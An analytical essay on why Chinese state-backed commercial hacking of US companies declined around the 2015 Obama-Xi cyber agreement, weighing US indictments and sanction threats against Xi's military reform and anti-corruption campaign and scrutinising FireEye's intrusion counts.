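# Why Chinese commercial hacking fell around the 2015 US-China cyber agreement

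## 2013 to 2015: the agreement and the case that US pressure worked

Commercial cyber espionage is hacking to steal trade secrets or other business information for the benefit of companies, rather than for political or military ends. In the years before 2015, hackers tied to the Chinese state stole such information from American firms on a very large scale. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced at the White House that neither government would conduct or knowingly support this kind of theft. Recorded Chinese intrusions into company networks fell steeply around that time. This looked like a rare diplomatic success against hacking, but the cause has been disputed since *Red Line Drawn*, a 2016 report by the security firm FireEye, dated the start of the decline to more than a year before the announcement.

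Some analysts credit American pressure for the decline in Chinese commercial hacking. Others credit Xi's reform of the Chinese military and his campaign against corruption, or suspect that the work moved to hackers who were harder to catch. The explanation based on American pressure came first, and the order of events from 2013 to 2015 seems at first to support it.

### Who was hacking, and what they took

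Much of the hacking came from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, especially the Third Department of its General Staff (3PLA), which handled signals intelligence. Its most notorious hackers belonged to Unit 61398 in Shanghai, which the security industry calls APT1 (for "advanced persistent threat", a skilled group that keeps returning to its targets). The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency, also ran hackers, and the state used contractors as well as its own staff. Some soldiers also hacked on the side for private clients or their own profit.

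The hackers took blueprints, test results and manufacturing processes, along with business information that had no military use. The Strategist, the blog of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, gives an example from a later US trade investigation. In 2012 the state oil company CNOOC asked Chinese military intelligence for information on American oil and gas firms to strengthen its hand in negotiations. The total cost of the hacking is uncertain. *A New Old Threat*, by Segal and Laskai, cites a commission's estimate that the United States lost more than $300 billion a year to intellectual property theft, with China responsible for 50 to 80 percent. That figure covers all intellectual property theft, not just hacking, and Segal and Laskai acknowledge that the effect of hacking on competitiveness is hard to measure.

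The US government accepted that states spy on one another, including by hacking, and objected only to spying that helps companies compete. When suspicion fell on China for the theft of some 22 million people's records from the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, the Director of National Intelligence, James Clapper, said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese". Adam Segal (2022), in *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge*, quotes him and notes how odd such scenes looked. He adds that several close American allies practise commercial espionage themselves, and that Chinese officials called the distinction between the two kinds of spying hypocritical, especially after Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. Xi's public acceptance of the distinction was therefore significant, and according to Burke (2021), in *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects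 for a Global Norm*, no Chinese leader had publicly accepted it before.

### What the two presidents agreed

According to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and confidential business data. The promise applied only to theft committed "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The two sides also promised timely answers to each other's requests for help with investigations, a ministerial dialogue twice a year and a hotline. None of these commitments was legally binding, as Lawfare points out.

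Two phrases limit the promise, the first being "knowingly support". If an officer rented out his unit's skills in the evenings, or a contractor stole designs for himself, Beijing could say that it had neither done the hacking nor known about it. Xi raised the point himself. The American Presidency Project's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015) records Obama saying that Xi had told him he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama replied that he could not vouch for every American either, but he wanted an assurance that the Chinese government was not sponsoring the thefts and would act on those it learned of. Much would therefore depend on how Beijing handled complaints.

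The clause about intent matters more, because it makes a breach depend on the purpose of a theft, which outsiders seldom see. Segal and Laskai note that attacks on defence contractors, or on makers of technology with both civilian and military uses, might fall outside the agreement because China could have national security reasons for them. Neither president explained where he drew the line between commercial and national security theft. The emptywheel blog post *CloudStrike's Own Announcement Makes It Clear It Doesn't Have Proof* (2015) shows how hard it would be to prove a commercial purpose. If hackers steal data on a new drug, the motive may become visible only years later, when a Chinese company sells a copy, and even then the company could have got the data another way. This is a problem for everything that follows, because security firms count break-ins whatever their purpose, while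 the agreement covered only theft for commercial gain.

### How Washington raised the cost

Until 2013 the US government mostly kept quiet about Chinese hacking. According to Segal, this was because naming the culprits might have revealed how the US had found them, and because the US wanted China's help with the world economy and with the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea.

In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant published a report on APT1 that tied Unit 61398 to intrusions at 141 organisations, 115 of them in the United States. The hackers' carelessness in Shanghai helped with attribution (establishing who was behind an intrusion). MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016) explains that they had logged in to their personal Facebook and Twitter accounts through the army's hacking infrastructure, which lay outside China's internet censorship. After Mandiant's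 report, Beijing could no longer plausibly deny the hacking. Around the same time the Department of Homeland Security gave internet providers the addresses that Chinese hacking groups used, and in March the national security adviser, Thomas Donilon, publicly complained of intrusions from China "on an unprecedented scale". Obama raised the matter with Xi at their Sunnylands summit in California that June, with little result.

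In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five officers of Unit 61398 for stealing trade secrets from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and other companies. Brookings' *Moving Past Snowden* quotes the attorney general as saying that these were the first charges the United States had ever brought against known state actors for hacking American commercial targets. Nobody expected a trial, since China would never hand the men over. The charges were meant to humiliate, by putting the officers' faces on FBI "Wanted" posters, and perhaps to lead to harsher measures. John Carlin, the assistant attorney general who ran the case, argued at the time that charges could justify sanctions, help diplomats make their case and win support from other governments, according to a news story archived by News Sniffer. Beijing pulled out of cybersecurity talks planned for July. In *DOJ to Charge Chinese Army Hacked U.S.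 Firms*, written that month at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, James Lewis expected the process to take several years and thought the best available outcome was a commitment, probably private, to scale back the hacking.

In April 2015 Obama escalated the pressure by signing Executive Order 13694, which let the Treasury freeze the assets of people and companies behind serious hacking and bar business with them. Brookings' *Will the United States Impose Cyber Sanctions on China?* notes that the order also reached those who benefited from commercial cyber espionage. A large state-owned company that trades abroad may have far more to lose from an American asset freeze than an army hacker in Shanghai, who has little at stake.

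At the end of August the Washington Post reported that the administration was preparing to use the order against Chinese companies and individuals, possibly within two weeks. The Week's *White House preparing sanctions against China over cyberthefts* quotes Rob Knake, a former White House cyber official, calling this an "even stronger move" than the indictments. The threat was forceful in large part because Xi was due in Washington in September for his first state visit, with a 21-gun salute and a state dinner, and sanctions on state-owned enterprises or senior officials would have spoiled it.

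Beijing sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to negotiate. He reportedly joined an all-night meeting with senior American officials that ended in "substantial agreement". Fortune (2015), citing press reports, said that officials had decided to avoid overshadowing Xi's visit, and the United States did not impose the sanctions. Days before the Rose Garden announcement, Xi told a group of chief executives that his government would neither engage in commercial theft nor encourage it.

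Lewis was among the first to give the administration credit. At the start of October, *James Lewis on the China Cyber Deal* (Wittes, 2015) reported his podcast remarks. Lewis said that the indictments had been "exceptionally painful" for the Chinese, that the PLA had lost prestige at home and abroad, and that Beijing, which did not much distinguish indictments from sanctions, dreaded a second round. This is one man's reading of how foreign officials felt, though his centre had been holding semi-official cyber talks with a Chinese institute since 2009. A year later he instead emphasised Beijing's own wish to modernise the PLA and reduce corruption. Carlin, speaking in the summer of 2016, credited an "all-tools" approach of charges, sanctions and diplomacy, which he compared to a giant "No trespassing" sign. In Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), Kevin Mandia,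 Mandiant's founder, credited his own firm's report, the indictment and the threat of sanctions. Carlin and Mandia knew the subject well, but they were crediting work they had a hand in.

### Agreeing and complying

Why Xi made the promise and why the hacking fell are separate questions, though discussions of the deal often treat them as one.

The threat of sanctions is a strong candidate for why China made the promise. The threat, Meng's trip and the agreement came within about a month of each other, and Xi had an obvious reason to want the subject settled before he landed. But there may have been other reasons. Some experts told the Los Angeles Times (2017) that Xi agreed because he wanted to stop military officials from enriching themselves through state hacking. China also later made similar promises to Britain and, in November, alongside the rest of the G20. The threat of American sanctions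 is unlikely to explain all of these promises, and they suggest that Beijing didn't think it was giving up much by making them.

Wanting to rescue the state visit gave Xi a reason to make a promise in September 2015, but he didn't need to keep it afterward. The sanctions threat that surfaced that August also can't have caused a decline in hacking that began in 2014. It could have helped sustain the decline, since Obama said at the press conference that he would use sanctions and other tools against hackers "either retrospectively or prospectively". But the case that American pressure started the decline has to rely on the indictment or the earlier Mandiant report.

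The best early evidence for that view was a Washington Post story by Ellen Nakashima on 30 November 2015, which Wittes (2015) quotes at length in *Maybe Those Chinese Cyber Espionage Indictments Weren't So Dumb*. Current and former US officials told her that the PLA had begun "dismantling its economic espionage apparatus" in the months after the indictment and had not substantially resumed such spying. Its leaders, with Xi's approval, had reviewed its hacking, cracked down on moonlighters who sold information to companies and tried to stop collection that did not serve national security. Wittes, who had earlier wondered whether the indictment was just clever public relations, found this persuasive.

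The dates fit, but the sources were mostly unnamed officials describing the success of their own government's policy, and a review that Xi approved and that targeted moonlighters could equally have been a domestic clean-up that happened to follow the indictment. Officials and private analysts also told Nakashima that the MSS was still conducting significant commercial espionage, so at most the indictment had changed one agency's behaviour. In July 2015, more than a year after the indictment, the FBI reported a 53 percent rise in its economic espionage cases and named Beijing-backed hackers as the main reason, according to Fortune (2015). Cases can trail thefts by a long time, so this doesn't refute the officials' account of an early retreat, but American investigators were evidently not seeing a decline yet.

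### Early doubts

Many people in Washington expected nothing from the deal. Clapper told Defense News that he was "somewhat of a skeptic". Bill Evanina, the government's counterintelligence chief, said companies had given "no indication" of any change. Segal's *The Top Five Cyber Policy Developments of 2015* cites Evanina's remark alongside more hopeful reports.

The most concrete challenge came on 19 October, when the security firm CrowdStrike published a list of intrusions it had blocked at its customers since the announcement. Menn (2015), in *China tried to hack U.S. firms even after cyber pact*, reported that the targets were five technology companies and two pharmaceutical companies. CrowdStrike's timeline showed eleven attempts, the first on 26 September, the day after the announcement. The firm attributed them "with a high degree of confidence" to several groups affiliated with the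 Chinese government, partly because of the servers and software they used. It said that the most likely aim was to steal trade secrets, and that the hackers had not bothered to change their usual methods of working and avoiding detection. Its co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch said, "We've seen no change in behavior" (Dilanian 2015, *Cybersecurity firm*).

Critics disputed both CrowdStrike's attribution of the hacking to the Chinese state and its inference about motive. Carr (2015), in *How "Hat-tribution" on China Has Harmed U.S. National Policymaking*, asked how CrowdStrike could tell state hackers from independent Chinese ones, and complained that the post also advertised the firm's software. The emptywheel post accepted the attribution for the sake of argument but disputed the motive. It argued that spies have security reasons to break into technology companies, and possibly drug makers too,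 since the US government had listed more than 25 pharmaceutical sites as critical infrastructure. Because CrowdStrike had stopped the hackers before they took anything, nobody could say what they would have done with it. Alperovitch partly retreated, saying that his firm was not accusing China of violating the agreement. FireEye called it "premature" to label the activity economic espionage.

The critics were right that eleven blocked attempts do not prove a breach. The list is also poor evidence on whether hacking had fallen, a question that got less attention at the time. It covered three weeks and one firm's customers, and CrowdStrike gave no figure for a comparable period in 2013 or 2014. If the usual number had been fifty, eleven would be a steep drop. The findings do show that the hacking did not stop immediately after Xi's promise.

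### Mattis's three scenarios

By December analysts had reports that the PLA was pulling back from hacking, that a civilian agency was still active, and that hackers were probing American firms as before. Peter Mattis (2015), in *Three Scenarios for Understanding Changing PLA Activity in Cyberspace*, was the first to set out the possible explanations in full. He assumed that the PLA was changing its behaviour and considered all three of his explanations credible. He warned that their causes could be operating together and would be hard to separate.

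In Mattis's best case, the PLA was leaving economic espionage because American pressure and publicity, together with Xi's military reform and anti-corruption drive, had left commanders unable to justify hacking that did nothing to prepare the army for war. Even then, he expected the PLA's interest in technology with military uses to make the change less clear-cut.

In the second scenario, the PLA was curbing soldiers who hacked for private customers on the side, much as Jiang Zemin had ordered it in 1998 to give up most of its businesses. Soldiers would still hack for military intelligence, the defence industry and national leaders. Outsiders would see a gradual drop in hacking, but some economic espionage would continue.

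In the worst case, the September promise was hollow because China's leaders had given the army's work for Chinese companies to the MSS. The indictments and the security firms' reports would have convinced them that the army's operations were "hopelessly compromised". The ministry had so far avoided exposure, largely through better tradecraft, and it was well placed to hire contractors whom Beijing could disown, or arrest when a foreign government complained.

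## June 2016: what FireEye counted and what the timing implies

When Mattis set out his scenarios, there were hints that Chinese hacking had slowed but no detailed count. Days before the 2015 summit, three security executives told Reuters they had noticed less of it in recent months. One of them, Mandia, said "the pace of new breaches feels like it's tempering" (Fortune, *Chinese computer hackers hit pause ahead of Obama summit*, 2015). FireEye, which had bought Mandia's firm, published *Red Line Drawn* on 20 June 2016. Sanger (2016), in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*, called it the first detailed study of Chinese hacking.

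### How FireEye counted

FireEye reviewed the activity between February 2013 and May 2016 of 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It found 262 compromises, which it defined as successful remote entries into a victim's network. Of these, 182 were at American organisations and 80 were elsewhere, including one at a private Chinese conglomerate. The evidence came from Mandiant's investigations at hacked companies, networks that FireEye monitored for clients, and data collected by its security products. Mandia said that more than 3,000 customers had FireEye equipment installed.

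This was a stricter test than the one CrowdStrike had used the previous October. Laura Galante, FireEye's director of threat intelligence, said in Fortune's *China's Cyber Spying on the U.S. Has Drastically Changed* (2016) that CrowdStrike had looked for signs that malware was still live, while FireEye wanted evidence of a person at a keyboard entering the network. Attempts that CrowdStrike blocked before they got in wouldn't have counted under FireEye's test. So both firms could have been right, since Chinese hackers may have kept trying after the agreement but succeeded much less often.

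FireEye dated the start of the decline to mid-2014 and noted a further drop before Xi's visit in September 2015. But thirteen of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. By comparison, the firm had tracked about 60 to 70 groups in 2013, FireEye analyst Will Glass said in FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says*. In April and May 2016, three groups got into four firms that made semiconductors or the chemicals used in them. Another group spent months inside an American technology company, where it packaged files on navigation software, probably to steal them.

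Galante told Fortune that FireEye had not observed any data theft in 2015 or 2016, although *Red Line Drawn* mentions a theft from a semiconductor firm in July 2015. She warned against reading much into the lack of observed theft. Investigators rarely catch theft as it happens, and a hacker who can read files inside a network may not need to copy them.

### How much of the fall came before the agreement

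FireEye published its monthly figures as a graph with a scale marked in intervals of 20, rather than as a table. Journalists and FireEye's own staff have given quite different numbers. The most useful accounts are in MIT Technology Review, a 2017 Cipher Brief article by a FireEye author, and Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less*.

| Account | High point | 2015, before the agreement | Latest figure |
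|---|---|---|---|
| MIT Technology Review | just over 70 (September 2013) | 10 (start of September) | none |
| The Cipher Brief | more than 60 (2013) | just over 30 (early 2015), then about two dozen | "a relative handful" |
| Dark Reading | more than 70 (April 2014) | 40 (July) | under 5 (May 2016) |

If the count ended up at five, most of the decline came before the agreement on either set of figures. By MIT Technology Review's figures, the count fell by about 60 before the agreement and by 5 afterward, so roughly nine-tenths of the decline came before it. By The Cipher Brief's figures, the count fell by about 36 before and 19 afterward, so about two-thirds came before.

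A likely reason for the gap is that the count was falling so fast that the exact date matters. If it was 40 in July and 10 at the start of September, it could easily have been about two dozen at some point in August. Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* (2016) dates the drop to ten a month to after the agreement. Misreading the graph by one month would therefore move a large part of the fall from one side of the agreement to the other. The gap can't be explained by supposing that The Cipher Brief was describing only the 182 American cases rather than all 262, because a count of American victims can't be higher than a count of all victims, and two dozen is more than ten.

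From April 2014 to July 2015, FireEye's count fell by about 30, or two a month. If Dark Reading and MIT Technology Review are both right, it then fell by another 30 within two months. Reuters also reported that the most dramatic drop came in the summer of 2015, in the run-up to the agreement. So the decline began more than a year before the agreement, but nearly half of it may have come in the last weeks before Xi's visit, while the Obama administration was preparing sanctions.

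### What the count can't show

FireEye's monthly figures must count a compromise again in each month that it was active. Several news stories described them as new break-ins, but at 60 or 70 new cases a month, FireEye would have passed its total of 262 within five months. One group, for instance, broke into an American software company in December 2012 and came back in 2014 and again in early 2016. The monthly count could therefore have fallen because hackers broke in less often, because victims removed them sooner, or both.

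The counts for the most recent months are also the least reliable. Galante said that FireEye's investigators were typically looking at activity from almost 200 days earlier, so in June 2016 the firm had probably not yet discovered many break-ins from the previous winter and spring. emptywheel's *Cyber-Goggles* (2016) raised this possibility soon after the report came out. Late discoveries would mostly raise the figures for the period after the agreement, though, so the drop after September 2015 would look smaller and the earlier decline would remain largely intact.

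Oren Falkowitz, a former National Security Agency analyst who ran another security company, objected in The Christian Science Monitor's *Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?* that FireEye was working from "a small sample size". That is a good reason to treat the reported 90 percent fall as approximate, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop from 70 active compromises to fewer than five. A change in who hired FireEye might distort the comparison more, and the firm didn't publish a count adjusted for its number of customers.

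Some of the hackers may have switched to targets in other countries. Russia isn't among the 25 countries besides the United States where FireEye counted compromises, so a group that moved from American to Russian companies would have dropped out of the figures even if it was as active as before. Costin Raiu of the Russian security firm Kaspersky Lab gave some evidence of such a shift in February 2016, when he told Dark Reading that attacks by Chinese groups on Russian targets had risen by 300 percent within two months. A shift to Russian targets would still have helped American companies, but it would not mean that China had given up commercial theft.

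FireEye counted political and commercial spying together, which is a bigger problem for judging the agreement. It often could not tell them apart, and gave stolen navigation technology as an example. Galante was "reluctant to say that this equates to economic espionage". FireEye also thought that its 72 groups included contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals, some of whom may have had little to do with the Chinese government. Compromises fell by 90 percent, but state-backed commercial cyber espionage could therefore have fallen by more or by less.

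emptywheel complained that FireEye had not shown where the decline was concentrated. A breakdown by agency would have been especially useful. If the PLA's groups had gone quiet after May 2014 while those of the MSS carried on, that would fit what officials had told Nakashima and strengthen the case for the indictment. If both had declined together, a cause that affected the whole Chinese state would look more likely. FireEye published neither figure. It did say that it saw no coordinated change in how the recently active groups worked. One of them used the same tools against chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016, while another appeared to stop breaking into American organisations and went after victims in Taiwan, India and Japan.

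The number of compromises also doesn't measure how much the hackers took. The Washington Free Beacon's *State Department Report Says Chinese Cyber Attacks 'Ongoing'* describes a State Department report from late June 2016 that pointed to the intrusions at the health insurers Anthem and Premera and at the Office of Personnel Management. Together they exposed the data of more than 100 million Americans. The hackers stole personal records rather than trade secrets, but these cases show how much damage a few intrusions can do in a year when the total is falling.

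### What American intelligence chiefs saw

US intelligence agencies had their own sources, so their view is a useful check on a count drawn from one company's business. In February 2016, Clapper was still noncommittal. According to The Diplomat's *Top US Spy Chief* (2016), he said private experts had found "limited ongoing cyber activity from China" but had not verified that the state was behind it or that anyone had used the data commercially.

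Michael Rogers, the director of the National Security Agency, went a little further on 5 April. He told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Chinese activity was "somewhat lower than prior to September of 2015". He said it was not yet clear whether China was keeping its promise, because the "million-dollar question" was whether the government was passing on to companies what it took. That summer John Brennan, the head of the CIA, also said that the intelligence agencies were uncovering fewer attacks from China, as MIT Technology Review reported. In later joint testimony covered by SC Media's *Intel officials*, Clapper, Rogers and a senior Pentagon official said China was still spying on American companies, but less than before. They too did not confirm that what China took was being used commercially.

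These statements support FireEye on the direction of the change, but only partly on its size and hardly at all on its timing. "Somewhat lower" suggests a much smaller drop than 90 percent. Rogers was comparing the periods before and after the agreement, so his testimony can't confirm that the decline began in 2014. If anything, it is mild evidence that hacking fell further around the time of the agreement. A year later Michael Collins, a senior CIA official, said the Chinese were still "very active" in targeting American industry. The Washington Times (2017) presented this as contradicting the security firms, but hackers can be very active and still be less active than in 2013.

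FireEye's layoffs are further, though weaker, evidence of the decline. In August 2016 the company announced it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, and its executives blamed the downturn in Chinese activity. A company that sells protection from hackers has little reason to invent a decline in hacking, although executives explaining layoffs may prefer to blame something outside the company.

### What the dates rule out

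The agreement can't have started a decline that began in mid-2014. Beijing probably wasn't cutting back early in anticipation of a deal either, since it was pulling out of cyber talks with Washington at the time.

American pressure may still have made a difference, because the timing of the decline fits the indictment of 19 May 2014 very closely. Dark Reading and FCW both give a count of more than 70 for April, so Chinese hacking was at or close to its peak in the month before the charges, and FireEye saw it start to fall soon afterward.

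FireEye's counts don't prove that the indictment caused the decline. Xi's military reform and anti-corruption campaign also overlapped with the decline. The charges named five men from a single unit, and it isn't obvious why dozens of other groups should have reacted. And because FireEye counted a compromise for as long as it was active, new break-ins may have started to fall before the total did, and perhaps before the indictment.

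Mandiant's 2013 report looks weaker as a direct cause. According to Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*, the count stood at about 60 in February 2013, when Mandiant published the report. It then rose, and fourteen months later was still above 70. Exposure evidently didn't make Chinese hackers as a whole cut back in the first year. FireEye, which had an interest in the matter, argued that the report probably helped indirectly, by giving the US government political support for confronting China. That is plausible, but the direct causes would then be the indictment and the threat of sanctions.

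The timing is also consistent with the agreement having deepened or prolonged the decline. If the count had kept falling by two a month after July 2015, it would have been about 20 in May 2016, but FireEye counted fewer than five. The projection is crude, and late discoveries would narrow the gap. Still, events in 2014 don't readily explain why the fall became so much steeper in the summer of 2015.

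FireEye suggested that Beijing might have arranged the summer drop to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit. If that had been the only reason, hacking should have picked up again after he went home, but FireEye saw no rebound by May 2016. Raiu likewise said of attacks on the United States that "Immediately after the signing of the agreement, there was silence". FireEye and CrowdStrike saw a less complete drop, since both found some continuing intrusions. The agreement is one obvious explanation for why hacking stayed low, although the PLA was also reorganising its hackers by the end of 2015.

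People at FireEye drew different lessons from the same data. Daniel McWhorter, its chief intelligence strategist, told MIT Technology Review that the agreement was feasible for China "because they had already changed direction". An article in The Cipher Brief said that the agreement "locked in a trend that was well underway", and that China had simply agreed to stop operations it no longer wanted. These readings fit the early decline, but a count of compromises can't show what Beijing wanted. They are also hard to reconcile with the summer of 2015, when China was still doing a good deal of hacking. "Locked in" does allow that the agreement may have made it harder for China to go back.

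Mandia thought that several forms of American pressure had "all contributed", and Galante added Xi's reforms. A combination of causes better fits a decline that began in one year and sped up in the next, but neither said how much each cause mattered. Goldsmith (2016), in *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*, suggested that the foreign and domestic causes may have worked together. He argued that by exposing the hackers, the United States may have shown Xi what people in his own government were doing without permission.

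## 2016 to 2017: military reform and the anti-corruption campaign as the cause

FireEye listed Xi's military and political changes first among the causes of the decline, and Sanger reported that American intelligence officials largely agreed. This account became the main rival to the view that American pressure had worked. It combines two explanations, which are supported by quite different evidence. One is that Xi's campaign against corruption made it dangerous for soldiers and their units to sell hacking services. The other is that Xi reorganised the military's hackers to prepare for war, which left them less room to steal for companies. An anti-corruption drive would mainly stop work that Beijing hadn't approved, while a reorganisation could also end work that Beijing had ordered.

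### Hacking for hire

The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* (2018) quotes Segal as writing that many hackers attacked targets for private gain after work, using infrastructure they had built during official hours. A FireEye author wrote in The Cipher Brief that Chinese groups were "famous for moonlighting" and that some of those attacking American companies also attacked Chinese ones. The author suspected that these groups were building centres of economic power outside Beijing's control, which would have bothered Xi even if the thefts did China no direct harm.

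The army had long done business on the side. According to MIT Technology Review, it was once involved in an estimated 20,000 businesses, from drug companies to brothels.

The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment *United States of America v. Wang Dong* (2014) gives the most detailed account of hackers working for a company. Prosecutors allege that Chinese firms hired Unit 61398 to provide information technology services, and that from about 2006 until at least 2009 the unit assigned one of the five officers, a programmer named Huang Zhenyu, to work for a state-owned company. His tasks included building a "secret" database of intelligence on the iron and steel industries, with information about American companies.

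If the unit assigned Huang this work, his superiors knew about it, although Dark Reading's description of the company hiring him suggests a second job. Whether the arrangement was corrupt depends on who kept the money and whether anyone in Beijing had approved it, and neither fact is public. China's official idea of national security includes economic security, as The Strategist notes, so an officer could have seen helping a state-owned company as part of his duty.

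Another detail in the indictment suggests that, at least at Unit 61398, breaking into American companies was part of the hackers' regular job rather than moonlighting. The hackers controlled their malware through internet domains. At one provider, they typically switched the domains on when business hours began in Shanghai, off at lunchtime and again at the end of the day, and left them off at weekends. Men hacking for themselves after work would presumably have been busiest in the evenings.

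### The purge inside the army

Xi announced in January 2013 that he would fight "tigers and flies", meaning corrupt senior and junior officials. At the end of June 2014 the Communist Party expelled Xu Caihou, a former vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. By January 2015 sixteen senior officers were under investigation for offences that included selling posts and ranks. The party expelled Guo Boxiong, another former vice chairman, in July 2015. The army also banned alcohol at its receptions, which MIT Technology Review interpreted as an attempt to prevent shady deals.

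By then, an officer who was renting out state equipment had good reason to be nervous. But the publicised cases against these commanders concerned bribes and promotions rather than hacking. The only direct report of action against the hackers is Nakashima's story, which Wittes quotes, and the unnamed officials she cites did not identify any unit, officer or punishment. There is no public record of the PLA disciplining a particular hacking unit for moonlighting.

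3PLA's leaders did rather well in the reform. *China's Strategic Support Force* (Costello and McReynolds 2018) lists the new force's senior officers and their previous jobs. 3PLA's director, Zheng Junjie, became a deputy commander of the force and head of its cyber branch, and one of 3PLA's deputy directors became a deputy chief of staff. We can't infer from their careers what happened to junior hackers. But Xi probably wouldn't have put 3PLA's director in charge of the army's hackers if he had thought 3PLA was full of corruption.

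This explanation also fits poorly with the account of experts cited by The Japan Times (2021), who said hackers working for the MSS were still running commercial sidelines years later. Xi either tolerated moonlighting outside the army or couldn't stop it.

### From 3PLA to the Strategic Support Force

Before the reform, several parts of the PLA had hackers. In *Chinese Intelligence Agencies*, Costello (2016) compared the Third Department (3PLA) to America's National Security Agency. 3PLA had at least twelve operational bureaus and three research institutes, and Unit 61398 belonged to its Second Bureau. A separate Fourth Department (4PLA) handled jamming and attacks meant to disable enemy networks. The navy, the air force, the missile force and the seven military regions had similar structures, and Costello wrote that outsiders didn't know how far these coordinated with the central departments.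 Security experts sometimes found several Chinese groups inside the same victim's network, apparently unaware of one another.

On 31 December 2015 Xi created the Strategic Support Force to bring these capabilities together. Its Network Systems Department took over 3PLA as its core and added 4PLA's electronic warfare and network attack units, along with psychological warfare. Costello and McReynolds call the method "bricks, not clay" because the PLA moved and renamed whole organisations instead of building new ones. They traced the moves through hundreds of tenders, contracts and research papers, in which the organisations' names changed but addresses, phone numbers and key staff stayed the same. Xi dissolved the force in April 2024, and its cyber units became a separate Cyberspace Force.

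The reform was mainly intended to help the PLA win wars. After watching the United States defeat Iraq in 1991, Chinese planners concluded that modern armies depended on their information systems and that crippling those systems early could decide a war. Doing so requires hackers to find weaknesses in the enemy's networks in peacetime and keep their access ready. But the PLA had put spying and attack in separate departments, so it would have had to improvise coordination between them as a war broke out. Chinese military scholars had been calling for a unified cyber command since the United States formed its own in 2009. The case for reform therefore predated Mandiant's report and had little to do with commercial theft.

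Commanders had reasons to take hackers off commercial work. The Strategist suggests that PLA leaders wanted units that had gained experience by stealing from companies to focus on building combat power. It cites Hao Yeli, a major general and former deputy head of 4PLA, who wrote in early 2016 about countering the "guilty presumption" that China's cyber troops mainly steal intellectual property. Her remark suggests that at least one senior officer had taken notice of American accusations.

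Costello expected central control to make intrusions fewer and more sophisticated. Planners would choose targets more carefully, and hackers would take fewer risks so that they could stay inside a network for a long time. He thought the military might still steal from industry, but to develop its own weapons and countermeasures. If he was right, a fall in the number of break-ins needn't mean an equal fall in what China learned from them.

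There is no evidence here that the PLA ordered its hackers to stop stealing for companies. Segal described the reform as "in effect" such an order. Costello and McReynolds show where the units went, but their analysis assumes that most units kept their old responsibilities, so it can't establish that 3PLA's hackers gave up any of theirs.

A later case suggests that some didn't. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Jia Wei* (2024), prosecutors accuse a member of Unit 61786, formerly part of 3PLA's First Bureau in Beijing, of hacking an American maker of communication devices between March and June 2017. Urgent Communications' *Chinese military unit infiltrated Motorola Solutions computers in 2017, U.S. government claims* identifies the victim as Motorola Solutions. On 14 March, twelve days after the hackers allegedly began trying to get in, Motorola sued its Chinese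 competitor Hytera for stealing trade secrets. According to the indictment, Jia and his accomplices were taking documents from Motorola's network about 35 hours later. They took 1,094 within about a week, including product development information and testing plans, and downloaded one document about Hytera four times.

These are allegations, and one case can't show how common such thefts were. The interest in Hytera so soon after the lawsuit points to a commercial purpose, although Beijing could claim a national security one because some of the documents concerned military devices. Prosecutors also say that other members of the unit took part. If the prosecutors are right, at least one former 3PLA unit was still stealing for Chinese companies more than a year after the reform.

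### Checking the dates

The Strategic Support Force can't have started the decline, because Xi created it about eighteen months after the decline began, when most of the fall in FireEye's count had already happened. The reform also took time to reach the hackers. In June 2016, Costello still found almost no information about what had happened to 3PLA's and 4PLA's cyber work. The new force may help explain why hacking stayed low in 2016, but military reform could have started the decline only if earlier reforms had an effect or units acted in anticipation.

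In earlier reforms, Xi set up and chaired a leading group on cybersecurity on 27 February 2014, and that June he established a PLA research centre for cyber intelligence. According to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Cyber Capabilities*, the leading group was part of an effort to end the confused division of cyber policy among ministries, the army and the intelligence services, which state media called "nine dragons managing the flood". But there is no evidence that either body stopped hackers from pursuing their targets, and FireEye still counted more than 70 active compromises two months after Xi set up the leading group.

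Whether commanders acted in anticipation of the reform is harder to test. The party had committed to military reform in November 2013, so commanders knew that change was coming. Some may have dropped private work that would look bad in a review, while others may have stolen more to prove that their units were worth keeping. Without evidence of what any commander did, anticipation could explain a decline at almost any date after 2013.

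The anti-corruption campaign fits the dates better, though not perfectly. Hacking stayed high for more than a year after Xi's "tigers and flies" speech, but the campaign reached the top of the army in 2014, and Xu's expulsion came within weeks of the start of the decline. Guo's expulsion came the following summer, when hacking was falling faster. The timing suggests a link, but the only evidence that the campaign reached the hackers themselves is still Nakashima's story, which supports the US pressure explanation equally well.

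### What Xi may have learned from Washington

Goldsmith had doubted that the 2015 agreement would change much. In autumn 2015 he considered three explanations for it: that the deal had little substance and China would carry on as before, that China had backed down over sanctions, or that Washington had made secret concessions. After reading FireEye's report, he proposed a fourth explanation that, unlike the first three, did not treat China as a single actor.

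Goldsmith noted that the costs the United States had imposed or threatened "have not in fact been hefty". He thought exposure had mattered more, because Xi learned from it about his own units. That helped Xi to centralise hacking and stop the misuse of state resources, so Goldsmith described this as less a story of "coercion" than of "cooperation". He cited a December 2015 talk at Harvard in which Carlin said that perhaps not everyone in the Chinese government knew what everyone else was doing, or had thought about the consequences, until the United States exposed it.

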